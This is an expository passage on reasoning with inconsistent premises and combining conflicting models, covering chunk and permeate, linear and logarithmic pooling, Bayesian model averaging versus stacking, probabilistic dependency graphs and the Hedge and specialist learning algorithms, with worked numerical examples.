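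((x + h)² − x²) / h = (2xh + h²) / h = 2x + h.

They then dropped the h and gave the answer as 2x, which is correct. When x is 3, for example, the ratio is 6.1 if h is 0.1 and 6.01 if h is 0.01, and the derivative is 6. But Nugraha, McKubre-Jordens and Diener (2020), in *Naïve Infinitesimal Analysis*, point out that the calculation treats h inconsistently. We can divide by h only if it isn't zero, yet we drop it at the end as if it were zero.

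Chunk and permeate separates the two assumptions about h:

1. The source chunk contains ordinary algebra, the definition of the derivative as a ratio, and the assumption that h is not zero. Dividing by h is allowed here, and the result is that the derivative of x² equals 2x + h.
2. Only an equation that gives the worked-out value of a derivative may leave the source chunk. "The derivative of x² equals 2x + h" therefore passes, but "h is not zero" does not.
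3. The target chunk contains ordinary algebra and the assumption that h is zero. Adding the equation from the source chunk gives 2x.

Nobody divides by zero, because the ratio stays in the source chunk.

Bergstra and Bethke (2014), in *Note on paraconsistency and reasoning about fractions*, set out the general method. Write Cn(X) for everything that follows from the premises X in classical logic. If S is the source chunk, T the target chunk, and R the set of statements that may pass, the conclusions are

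Cn(T ∪ (Cn(S) ∩ R)).

We derive everything we can in the source, keep only the statements in R, add them to the target, and derive everything we can there. R serves as a bridge rule. If there are more than two chunks, or if information flows in both directions, we repeat the exchange in rounds.

Bergstra and Bethke use the method for a contradiction in school arithmetic. The numerator of a fraction is its top number. The sum ½ + ½ is 2/2 if we add the top numbers over the shared denominator, but 4/4 if we use the general rule a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/bd. If the two results are equal, their numerators should be equal too, so 2 equals 4. They keep the rules about numerators and denominators in a source chunk, where fractions with the same denominator can be added but 2/2 and 4/4 need not be equal. Their target chunk allows cancelling, so 4/4 equals 2/2 and the general rule for adding fractions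 follows. The rules about numerators and denominators don't pass into the target chunk, so the contradiction can't be derived there.

Even if two chunks are each consistent, passing information between them can produce a contradiction. If "h is not zero" could pass into the target chunk of the calculus example, it would contradict the assumption there that h is zero. Bergstra and Bethke rule out such a contradiction in their own example by showing that a version of the rational numbers satisfies everything in the target chunk and everything that passes into it.

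### Objections to chunk and permeate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* raises the objection that anyone who believes the conclusion should believe all the premises used to reach it, but nobody can consistently believe both that h is zero and that it isn't. On this view, chunk and permeate may describe how people discover results, but only an argument from a single set of premises can justify them.

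Mathematics has two such arguments for the derivative of x². The first, from the nineteenth century, defines the derivative as a limit, the value that the ratio approaches as h approaches zero. The second uses non-standard analysis, a consistent theory that includes infinitely small numbers. In this theory h is never zero, and the derivative is the ordinary number infinitely close to 2x + h, which is 2x. The encyclopedia notes that this closely parallels the chunk method, because non-standard analysis removes h at the same step where the chunk method sets it to zero.

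These theories explain why the calculus gives the right answers despite its contradictory assumptions, just as the Earth's spherical shape explains why a flat map works. But they answer the objection only for cases like this one. Philosophers have also applied chunk and permeate to Bohr's model of the atom, where its use needs a separate justification.

Heyninck, Verdée and Heeffer (2017), in *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus*, make a different criticism. They first show that weakening the logic of "not" is not enough to save the early calculus, because every statement still follows in their reconstruction. For example, if h is zero, then h = 2h, and if we may also divide by h, then 1 = 2. This argument doesn't use explosion, so a logic that only blocks explosion won't stop it. Keeping the two assumptions in separate chunks does stop it, but Heyninck and colleagues find conceptual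 and technical faults in chunk and permeate as an account of how people reason with the early calculus.

Part of the difficulty is that someone has to choose the chunks and decide what may pass between them. These choices are easy in the calculus example because we already know the answer should be 2x. Someone working with a new inconsistent theory would have less to guide them.

Heyninck and colleagues propose an adaptive logic, in which a reasoner draws some conclusions provisionally and withdraws them if a contradiction appears. A formula may pass from one chunk to another only if it preserves consistency. For x², such a rule would admit "the derivative equals 2x + h" into the target chunk and keep out "h is not zero". This makes the choice of formulas less arbitrary, but two formulas may each be safe to admit alone and still cause a contradiction together. The reasoner must then choose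 between consistent subsets, as the person with the cold radiator did.

### What the calculations cost

The number of maximal consistent subsets can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts. A list with ten unrelated pairs of contradictory premises has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such subsets, because the reasoner can keep either member of each pair. Thirty pairs produce more than a billion. A program doesn't always have to list every subset to answer a question, but finding the answer without listing them is often hard too.

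*Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (Bienvenu and Bourgaux, 2020) studies how to reason from databases whose entries can conflict with a trusted set of background rules. A "repair" is a maximal set of entries that is consistent with the rules. The paper considers cautious and bold inference, and a stricter kind that uses only entries that appear in every repair. If one repair lists an animal as a boa and the only other lists it as a rattlesnake, a cautious reasoner concludes that it is a snake. The stricter method can't, because neither entry is in both repairs.

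They measured how computation time grows with the size of the database when the rules and the question stay the same. Without priorities, bold inference and the stricter kind are both tractable, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the database's size. When priorities determine which repairs count, all three kinds of inference become intractable under each of the three definitions of a best repair they examined. A ranking can lead to a more useful answer, as it did with the radiator, but that answer may be much harder to compute.

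Bienvenu and Bourgaux also offer an approximation that is faster to compute. Their "grounded" repair is a single set of entries contained in every best repair under one of the definitions, and a program can find it in polynomial time from the data and its conflicts. Conclusions drawn from it are safe under that definition, but a full search may find others.

Possibilistic logic needs relatively few steps because the reasoner only has to find the first layer that causes a contradiction. This takes at most one consistency check per layer, although a single check can be slow when the premises are complicated. Brewka's method avoids drowning but may have to build many subsets.

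Chunk and permeate with a one-way flow needs only one exchange, but the reasoner still has to find the useful deductions in each chunk. The adaptive version must also determine whether a formula is safe to admit. In first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to the logic of "and", "or" and "not", no procedure can do this in every case. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but may never end if there is none.

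### Ranks are not weights

Most of these systems rank premises or separate them without measuring how much each should count. Possibilistic logic does attach a number between 0 and 1 to each premise, but a conclusion is only as certain as the weakest premise in its best derivation, and only the order of the numbers affects which premises the reasoner keeps. If one source at level 0.7 says that a bridge is open and three independent sources at 0.6 say that it's closed, the reasoner concludes that it's open, and would do so even if there were a hundred sources at 0.6.

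Another method that Benferhat and colleagues discuss keeps only the consistent subsets with the most premises. This takes the number of premises into account but gives each one equal weight. The three subsets in the radiator example each have two premises, so they tie. If the person writes "the radiator is not warm" on the list a second time in different words, the two subsets that contain it grow to three premises, and the method yields the conclusion that the radiator is cold, even though the person has no new evidence.

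The lack of weights matters most when models give numerical answers. When the two weather models give a 30 and a 70 per cent chance of rain, a cautious reasoner can conclude only that the chance is one or the other, and a bold reasoner accepts both figures. Ranking the models selects one of the two figures, and only numerical weights can produce a figure in between.

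## Mathematical ways to weight models that disagree

Suppose one weather model gives a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and another gives 20 per cent. A forecaster who trusts the first model more gives it a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Pooling combines the two forecasts into one, and the two best-known pooling formulas give different answers.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Linear pooling takes the weighted average, like the mixtures discussed earlier:

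0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Logarithmic pooling raises each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Write Pᵢ(x) for the probability that model i gives to outcome x, and wᵢ for the model's weight, where the weights add up to 1. The pooled probability is

P(x) = P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ ÷ Z,

where Z is the total of these products over all the outcomes. Dividing by Z makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the product for rain is 0.9^0.6 × 0.2^0.4, or 0.493, and the product for no rain is 0.1^0.6 × 0.8^0.4, or 0.230. The pooled chance of rain is 0.493 ÷ 0.723, which is about 0.68.

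If any model with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too. For example, if the second model gave rain zero probability, the logarithmic pool would also give it zero, while the linear pool would still give it 0.54.

The two rules can differ much more when the models forecast a quantity. Suppose two equally weighted models forecast tomorrow's temperature as bell curves with a standard deviation of 1°C, one centred on 10°C and the other on 20°C. Linear pooling produces a curve with two peaks, at 10°C and 20°C. Logarithmic pooling produces a single bell curve centred on 15°C, just as narrow as the originals, although both models give almost no probability to temperatures near 15°C. The two-peaked curve is the sensible summary if one of the models is right, but the single peak is better if one model runs too cold and the other too warm. *Fusion of Probability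 Density Functions* (Koliander et al., 2022) surveys many such rules and concludes that none is universally accepted.

### What each rule preserves

Both rules preserve unanimity, meaning that if every model gives the same probabilities, the pool does too. They differ on two other properties that seem reasonable.

Linear pooling, unlike logarithmic pooling, gives the same answer whether we group outcomes before or after pooling. Statisticians call this the marginalisation property. Suppose one model gives snow a probability of 0.4, rain 0.1 and dry weather 0.5, while another gives snow 0.1, rain 0.4 and dry weather 0.5. Both models give wet weather a probability of 0.5. With equal weights, linear pooling gives snow and rain 0.25 each, so the probability of wet weather is still 0.5. Logarithmic pooling gives them about 0.22 each, so the probability of wet weather falls to 0.44. If a forecaster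 had grouped snow and rain before pooling, logarithmic pooling would also have given 0.5.

The other property is that a rule gives the same result whether we update on new evidence before or after pooling. Statisticians call such a rule externally Bayesian. In the example with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2, the forecaster might see a barometer reading that is four times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of rain by four. If the forecaster updates each model separately, 0.9 becomes 0.97 and 0.2 becomes 0.5, and their linear pool is 0.78. Updating the linear pool of 0.62 gives 0.87. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.90 either way.

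| | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an answer on which all models agree completely | yes | yes |
| Same answer whether we group outcomes before or after pooling | yes | no |
| Same answer whether we update before or after pooling | no | yes |

According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can have both of the last two properties. The only exception is a rule that copies one model, which isn't pooling. The paper also reports that several statisticians have replied that a pooled forecast isn't any one person's belief and so needn't behave like one. This reply is good for a committee but weaker for a single reasoner with several models, who will act on the pooled forecast as if it were a belief.

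The linear pool fails the updating test because its weights stay fixed. If Bayes' rule also changes the weights, as in the earlier mixture of two weather models, the first model's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.78 and the weighted average of the updated forecasts is 0.87, the same result as updating the pooled forecast.

### Weights that vary by subject

Giving each model extra weight on its own specialism can fail, as *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains. The paper describes a theorem about rules that preserve unanimity and calculate each event's pooled probability only from the models' probabilities for that event. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the only such rules are linear pools in which each model's weight is the same for every event.

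A model that specialises in snow might give probabilities of 0.7 for snow, 0.2 for rain and 0.1 for dry weather, while a model that specialises in rain gives 0.2 for snow, 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather. A forecaster who trusts each model completely on its own subject gets 0.7 for snow and 0.6 for rain, which add up to 1.3. The forecaster can still change the weights with conditions such as season or region, because all outcomes under the same conditions then share the same weights.

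Considering one event at a time can also waste information about which model to trust. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of Mr X, who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The answers to the second question can show that one professor's opinion on the first deserves no weight. A linear pool with fixed weights uses only the answers about residence.

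### Choosing between the rules

Dietrich and List argue that the choice of pooling method depends on the evidence behind the forecasts. They recommend a logarithmic pool when all the forecasts rest on the same evidence, and multiplying the probabilities without averaging them when each forecast rests on separate evidence.

Suppose two models both start at a 50 per cent chance of rain, and each reaches 70 per cent after using different, independent evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds to 49/9, a probability of about 84.5 per cent. Both pooling rules preserve unanimity, so they would return 70 per cent and effectively count only one of the two pieces of evidence. Preserving unanimity is a mistake in this case, but if the models had used the same data, 84.5 per cent would count it twice.

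The choice of pooling rule can also depend on how we measure accuracy. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a result by Neyman and Roughgarden. They start from a measure of error that rewards honest forecasts, then find the pooling rule with the largest guaranteed advantage over picking one model at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. The paper also studies how to adjust the weights in logarithmic pooling round by round.

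The logarithmic score penalises a forecast by −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. On this score, the logarithmic pool of 0.68 in the rain example beats a random pick by an average of 0.47 bits whether or not it rains. The linear pool of 0.62 beats it by 0.73 bits if the day is dry but by only 0.33 if it rains, so its guaranteed advantage is smaller. If the penalty is the squared error, the linear pool, not the logarithmic one, has the same advantage in both cases.

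These results assume that someone has already chosen the weights. The next two methods calculate them from data.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging is linear pooling with weights that come from Bayes' rule. Each model Mᵢ starts with a prior probability of being the true one, and its weight after seeing the data is

wᵢ = P(Mᵢ) × P(data | Mᵢ) ÷ Z,

where P(data | Mᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the data, and Z again makes the weights add up to 1. The method assumes that exactly one of the candidates is true. If that holds and the priors are right, it is the best way to combine them.

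Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, distinguish this "M-closed" situation from two others. In an M-complete problem, a true model exists but is not among the candidates, which people use because they are easier to calculate with or explain. Physicists who study the atomic nucleus are roughly in this position. In an M-open problem, people know that none of the candidates is true but cannot write down the true model.

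Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, define M-open problems more strictly, as those for which nobody can even conceive of a true model. They suggest that a model's weight then expresses a "pseudo-belief" in the model as a means of prediction. On this interpretation, it makes sense to give weight to a model that treats an ice rink as frictionless, even though nobody thinks such a rink is real.

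### A fair coin and two wrong models

A coin shows what can go wrong when no candidate is true. The coin is fair, but one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.7. They start with equal weights, and the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. The odds in favour of the 0.4 model are then

(0.4⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰) ÷ (0.7⁵⁰ × 0.3⁵⁰) = (0.24 ÷ 0.21)⁵⁰ ≈ 794.

Bayesian model averaging gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to the false model that puts the probability of heads at 0.4, so the averaged prediction is also about 0.4. More data gives the false model even more weight. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in its favour are about 10²⁹ to 1.

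The average settles on this model because it is the closer of the two to the truth. Statisticians measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x) ÷ q(x)),

which is the average extra penalty, under the logarithmic score, for forecasting q when the true probabilities are p. It is 0.029 bits a toss for the 0.4 model and 0.126 bits for the 0.7 model. The difference is small, but over 100 tosses it adds up to 9.6 bits, which is odds of about 794 to 1. Yao and colleagues note that when every candidate is false, Bayesian model averaging eventually puts all its weight on the one with the smallest divergence.

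Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate on data held out from fitting. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the statistician leaves out one data point, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing point. After doing this for all n points, the statistician finds the weights that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(Σₖ wₖ P(yᵢ | the other data, Mₖ)).

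The coin models have no parameters to fit, so leaving out a toss doesn't change their predictions. If the 0.4 model has weight w, the combined chance of heads is 0.4w + 0.7(1 − w). When half the recorded tosses are heads, the best single forecast is 0.5, which requires w = 2/3. Stacking therefore gives the 0.4 model a weight of 2/3 and the 0.7 model a weight of 1/3, and it predicts 0.5, although neither model does. The weight of 2/3 is not the probability that the 0.4 model is true.

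Stacking works here because the true probability of heads lies between the two models' predictions. If the models gave heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, no weighted average could reach 0.5, and stacking would give all the weight to the 0.6 model.

Averaging can also be wrong for models that describe different influences. Suppose cold weather and darkness each independently add 10 units to electricity demand, and one model includes only the cold while another includes only the darkness. On a cold, dark day demand rises by 20 units, but each model predicts a rise of 10, so combining them with weights that add up to 1 also gives 10. Le and Clarke give a mathematical example of this kind and argue for dropping the rule that the weights must add up to 1. With a weight of 1 on each model, the prediction is 20. This works for forecasts of a quantity, but combining whole probability distributions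 with these weights would give a total probability of 2.

### Experiments with known answers

Yao and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data. In one experiment, the data followed a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidate models were bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the amount of data grew, Bayesian model averaging moved towards the model centred on 3. Stacking combined several models, and its forecasts scored better except on extremely small samples. Stacking could not recover the true curve, because a mixture of these bell curves is wider than each of them.

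They then added extra copies of the model centred on 4 while keeping the sample at 15 data points. Each copy had its own prior probability, so Bayesian model averaging gave that model more total weight as copies were added, and the averaged forecasts got worse. The copies made no real difference to stacking because they added no new forecasts to choose from. The same problem with duplicates arose when the person with the cold radiator wrote one premise twice. It matters in practice because a list of models often contains several similar ones. Yao and colleagues note that statisticians have also proposed priors that correct for it.

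Another set of experiments used an outcome that depended on 15 variables. When each candidate model contained only one of the variables, so that all of them were false, stacking predicted best overall. Bayesian model averaging beat methods that selected a single model, but it lost this advantage as the data grew and it too settled on one model.

The next experiment's result is more surprising because one of the candidate models was true. The smallest model had one variable, and each larger model added another, up to all 15. With large samples, nearly all the methods put their weight on the full model, but Bayesian model averaging did much worse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors for the unknown quantities inside each model. Suppose the data place one such quantity between −1 and 1. Widening its prior's spread from 100 to 1,000 barely changes the model's predictions but makes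 the model about ten times less probable. Bayesian model averaging performs best on average across problems drawn from its priors, but this experiment used one fixed problem.

In these simulations, stacking weights were unstable when there were fewer than five data points for each quantity to estimate, because the usual shortcut for estimating accuracy on held-out data worked poorly.

Yao and colleagues also applied the methods to real data, including a data set of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained unsafe levels of arsenic. The models predicted which households would switch to a safer well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model that could fit curved relationships. It also gave 0.09 to a simple model, although that model was a special case of the flexible one. The flexible model's curve behaved oddly for households very close to a safe well, and the simple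 model smoothed it slightly.

In US Senate voting data with 94 observations, stacking gave almost no weight to any model that contained one of two closely related explanations of how people vote, while Bayesian model averaging gave those models some weight. Nobody knows the right answer, so this case shows only that the methods can disagree on real data.

Yao and colleagues prefer to build a larger model that includes all the candidates as special cases, and recommend stacking when this is too difficult.

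### What theory guarantees about stacking

In *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) prove that for linear and logistic regression, stacking does at least as well as the best single candidate model as the data grow. Le and Clarke prove a related result, that the error on held-out data approaches the error a Bayesian would expect on new data.

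Both proofs assume that some true process generates the data, even if nobody can write it down. Le and Clarke say their result has no clear meaning in a problem that is M-open in their strict sense, because there is then no true distribution for the error to approach. The proofs also guarantee little about small samples, or about a future that differs from the past. If someone swapped the fair coin for one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the old stacking weights would still give a prediction of 0.5.

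### Statistical models written by a language model

In a method called Large Language Bayes, a person describes a problem in ordinary words, a language model writes many small statistical programs as candidate models, and Bayesian model averaging combines their answers. Nobody has reason to expect any of these programs to be exactly true.

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, replaced the averaging step with a form of stacking. For each of three hazards (hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires), they had the language model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B write 250 programs to predict the yearly losses of US counties. They discarded duplicates and programs that didn't run. For each hazard, they used 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing.

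| Task | Largest weight, Bayesian model averaging | Largest weights, stacking | Test score, averaging | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Bayesian model averaging put almost all its weight on one program in every task, as the theory predicts, and stacking spread the weight over two or three. The scores (higher is better) are nearly identical. For hurricanes, stacking did about equally well even though it gave practically no weight to the program that averaging had weighted most heavily.

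Bhide and colleagues think the wider spread better reflects the uncertainty about which program to use, though they grant that they haven't shown the weights to be correct. Ten test counties are too few to detect a modest difference in accuracy. The study also approximated the held-out scores and used a penalty that pulled the weights towards those of Bayesian model averaging, so it isn't a pure test of stacking. It confirms that averaging can collapse onto one false model, but gives no evidence that the collapse harmed the predictions.

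### Local models that no joint distribution can fit

Pooling and stacking require every model to answer the same question. Partial models often answer different but overlapping questions, and they can conflict in ways that comparing them two at a time will not reveal.

Suppose three councillors, Jones, Khan and Lee, each vote yes or no. Three analysts each studied a different pair, using different sets of past votes. Each analyst's model gives a 90 per cent chance that the pair will vote differently. All three models also give each councillor a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, so any two models agree about the councillor they share. Any two models are also consistent with each other. But if Jones usually differs from Khan, and Khan usually differs from Lee, then Jones and Lee usually vote the same way, which contradicts the third model.

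The three models can't all be right about the same vote. With only two possible votes, at least two of the three councillors must vote alike, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of votes. Under any joint distribution, the average probability that a pair differs is therefore at most 2/3, but the models' probabilities average 0.9.

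### Probabilistic dependency graphs

*Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson and Halpern, 2021) introduces a way to store conflicting probabilities and calculate with them. Each variable is a node in a graph. An arrow from X to Y carries a table of probabilities for Y given each value of X, and a number β for how confident the person building the graph is in that table. Several arrows can point to the same variable, even when their tables conflict.

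In one example, a visitor to a strange district is 95 per cent sure that guns are illegal there, but gives only a 10 per cent chance that "floomps" are. The visitor then suspects that "floomp" is another word for a gun, and so gives a 92 per cent chance that the two have the same legal status. Given the first two beliefs, that chance can't be above 15 per cent. A standard Bayesian network always represents one consistent distribution, so the visitor would have to revise at least one of these beliefs at once. With a dependency graph, the visitor can add the new belief as an arrow, then remove it later or look up the law.

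To measure the conflict, Richardson and Halpern score each possible joint distribution μ by how far it departs from the tables:

Inc(μ) = Σ β × (average over X of D(μ(Y|X) ‖ p(Y|X))).

The sum runs over the arrows, and p(Y|X) is the table on each arrow. The inconsistency of the graph is the lowest score of any joint distribution. It is zero if some distribution matches every table.

For the councillors, draw arrows from Jones to Khan, from Khan to Lee and from Lee to Jones, each with a confidence of 1. The best distribution makes each pair differ with a probability of 2/3, as close to 0.9 as all three can get together. The divergence for each arrow is then

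(2/3) log₂((2/3) ÷ 0.9) + (1/3) log₂((1/3) ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.290 bits,

and the total for the three arrows is about 0.87 bits. The distribution that achieves this gives a probability of 1/6 to each of the six combinations in which the councillors are not unanimous.

We use this best distribution to answer questions. If Jones votes yes and Khan votes no, it gives Lee an even chance of voting yes, because the models for Lee now make opposite predictions of equal strength. The compromise depends on our confidence in each model. If we trusted the model of Jones and Khan completely, that pair would keep its probability of 0.9, and the probabilities for the other two pairs would fall to 0.55.

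Oddly, the best distribution gives unanimous votes zero probability, so if Jones and Khan both vote yes, Lee is certain to vote no. None of the three models contains this certainty. It arises because giving unanimous votes any probability would move the pairs further from 0.9.

The full score also has a structural part, which measures how well a distribution fits the pattern of arrows, regardless of the numbers in the tables. A number γ weights this part, and the calculation above omits it by setting γ to zero. When γ and all the confidences equal 1, the method amounts to multiplying the tables together, as in an older kind of diagram called a factor graph, and a unanimous vote has a probability of about 0.4 per cent.

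Richardson and Halpern prefer a small γ. In their example, two sources both put a probability at 0.7. With γ close to zero the combined answer stays at 0.7, but multiplying the sources' probabilities and rescaling raises it to about 0.85. They consider 0.7 the natural answer because the sources agree. By Dietrich and List's argument, though, 0.85 is right if each source has independent evidence and started from even odds. The diagram doesn't record where the tables came from, so the person using it has to decide which answer fits.

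Thimm (2009), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, instead measures conflict as the smallest total change to the stated probabilities that would make them consistent. The three probabilities for the councillors add up to 2.7, but consistent ones could add up to at most 2, so the measure is 0.7. This is easier to interpret than a number of bits, but it doesn't identify a single repair. Lowering all three probabilities to 2/3 is the same total change as lowering one to 0.2 and leaving the others at 0.9. Thimm also calculates how much each statement contributes to the inconsistency, using a method from game theory for dividing a coalition's gains among its members.

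A dependency graph produces a joint distribution, as a global theory would, but it also records the conflict between the separate models. Richardson and Halpern stress that the distribution alone leaves out this important information. For the councillors, the distribution shows that each pair differs with a probability of 2/3, but not that all three analysts had put that probability at 0.9.

### How hard the calculation is

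The councillors have only eight possible combinations of votes, but the number doubles with each extra yes/no variable, so a direct search for the best distribution soon becomes impossible. In *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, Richardson, Halpern and De Sa (2023) show that no method is likely to avoid this problem in every case. Dependency graphs include Bayesian networks as a special case, and answering questions about those is already NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all of them. They also prove that measuring a graph's inconsistency is equivalent to answering questions about the graph, so it is no easier.

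They also give a method that is fast when the graph's "treewidth", which measures how far its connections are from forming a tree without loops, stays below a fixed limit. The time then grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of variables, so doubling the number of variables makes it take about 16 times as long. A long chain of models, each sharing a variable with the next, easily stays below the limit, but a large collection in which every model overlaps with every other does not.

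## Guarantees for learners that combine partial forecasters

Stacking chooses its weights using past data, and its guarantees assume that some true process generates the data. Prediction with expert advice is a harder problem, in which a learner forecasts one event at a time, sees the outcome, and adjusts the weights of its models before the next forecast. The outcomes may follow any pattern, including one that an opponent picks to make the learner fail. No method can guarantee accurate forecasts under these conditions, but some methods guarantee that the learner will do almost as well as the best of its models.

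### The Hedge algorithm

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) describes a gambler who keeps losing on horses and lets his friends bet for him. He divides a fixed sum among them before each race, and wants to finish the season with nearly as much money as if he had given the whole sum to the luckiest friend every time. Freund and Schapire solve this problem with an algorithm called Hedge.

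All the models usually start with equal weights. In each round the learner forecasts with the weighted average of the models' forecasts, and the outcome gives each model a loss between 0 and 1. The learner then updates each model's weight wᵢ from its loss ℓᵢ:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × e^(−ηℓᵢ) ÷ Z.

Dividing by Z makes the weights add up to 1 again. The learning rate η sets how much a single round changes the weights.

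Suppose two equally weighted models forecast a 90 and a 20 per cent chance of rain, η is 1, and the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day). If it rains, the losses are 0.1 and 0.8, and the weights become 0.67 and 0.33. If the models repeat their forecasts the next day and it stays dry, the losses are 0.9 and 0.2, and the weights return to one half each. This is because each model's total loss is now 1, and with equal starting weights, Hedge's weights depend only on these totals.

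A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. With N models, T rounds and η = √(8 ln N / T), Hedge's regret is never more than

√((T/2) ln N),

a form of the bound that Neuteboom (2020) gives in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*. For 10 models and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 34 units. If the best model loses 200 units over those rounds, the learner loses at most 234. A hundred times as many models would raise the bound only to 59. The bound also grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round is at most 0.034 over 1,000 rounds and 0.011 over 10,000.

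The proof follows the total weight W of all the models when the learner skips the rescaling. W starts at 1. If the best model's total loss is L*, its own weight ends at e^(−ηL*) ÷ N, so W can't end below that. But W also shrinks whenever the learner does badly, because the learner's loss comes from models whose weights are about to fall. By an inequality of Hoeffding's, a round in which the learner loses ℓ multiplies W by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). If the learner's total loss is L, then

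e^(−ηL*) ÷ N ≤ W ≤ e^(−ηL + η²T/8), hence L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to favour the best model. Increasing η shrinks that term but enlarges the second, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The recommended η makes the two terms equal, at about 17 each for 10 models and 1,000 rounds.

The proof doesn't require any model to be true, or one round to resemble another. Freund and Schapire even let an opponent set the losses after seeing the learner's weights. Their bound was looser, at about 70 in the example, but it falls to about 9 if the best model is known in advance to lose no more than 10 units. If the number of rounds isn't known, the learner can lower η as it goes, which gives a bound of 48 after 1,000 rounds. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm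 has a worst-case bound that grows more slowly than √(T ln N).

Hedge's guarantee is relative to the best single model, whereas stacking is designed to find the best mixture. If the loss is the logarithmic score in natural logarithms and η is 1, Hedge is the same as Bayes' rule. With the two models of the fair coin, the Bayesian average gives any sequence of tosses at least half the probability that the better model gives it, so it never loses more than 1 bit to that model. This holds even as the average settles on the false forecast of 0.4. Over 100 tosses with 50 heads, a steady forecast of 0.5 would have lost 2.9 fewer bits than the 0.4 model, but neither model made that forecast.

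### Models that forecast only sometimes

Hedge needs a forecast from every model in every round. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) adapts this kind of algorithm to models that may abstain. It calls these models specialists, which are awake when they make a forecast and asleep otherwise. One use is sorting news articles by topic, with a specialist for each word that is awake only when an article contains that word. There may be around 100,000 words, but each article contains few of them, so the calculation is fast.

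The learner averages the forecasts of the awake specialists, updates their weights, and rescales those weights so that their total stays the same. It leaves the weights of the sleeping specialists alone. Suppose a general weather model has a weight of 0.5, a winter model 0.3 and a storm model 0.2. On a calm winter day the storm model is asleep, the general model gives a 40 per cent chance of rain, and the winter model gives 80 per cent. The combined forecast is

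(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) ÷ 0.8 = 0.55.

If it rains, Bayes' rule changes the first two weights to 0.36 and 0.44, which still add up to 0.8, and the storm model's weight stays at 0.2.

Freund and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed mixture of specialists rather than the best single specialist, since there may be no specialist that is awake in every round. For the logarithmic score, their theorem also implies that the learner loses at most ln(1/p) more than any given specialist over the rounds in which that specialist is awake, where p is the specialist's starting weight. With ten equally weighted specialists, this bound is ln 10, or 3.3 bits. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) also counts regret against a specialist only over the rounds in which it is awake.

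*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2025) describes an "abstention trick" in which the learner treats a sleeping model, one that gives no forecast, as if it had made the same forecast as the combination. The model then has no influence on the forecast, and its weight stays the same because it did neither better nor worse than the learner. The learner can therefore use the weather model that covers rain but not wind without borrowing a probability of wind from another model.

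The method doesn't ensure that answers to different questions are consistent, however. If the learner treats "rain" and "rain with wind" as separate rounds, it can still give the second a higher probability than the first. The guarantee limits how much accuracy the learner can lose to such mistakes over many rounds, but it doesn't rule them out on any particular day.

### Which model should the reasoner revise?

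People who object to contradictory models often ask which models the reasoner should revise when an observation fits one and not another. It could revise one of the two, both, or all of its models. These critics argue that without an answer, the reasoner has given up on learning from evidence. Egan raised a similar problem for fragments of belief.

Under the specialist algorithm, the reasoner adjusts the weight of each model that made a forecast about the observation, according to how well it did, and leaves the other weights unchanged. In the example, rain shifted weight from the general model to the winter model and provided no evidence about the storm model. The reasoner doesn't need to decide which model is true, or whether any of them is.

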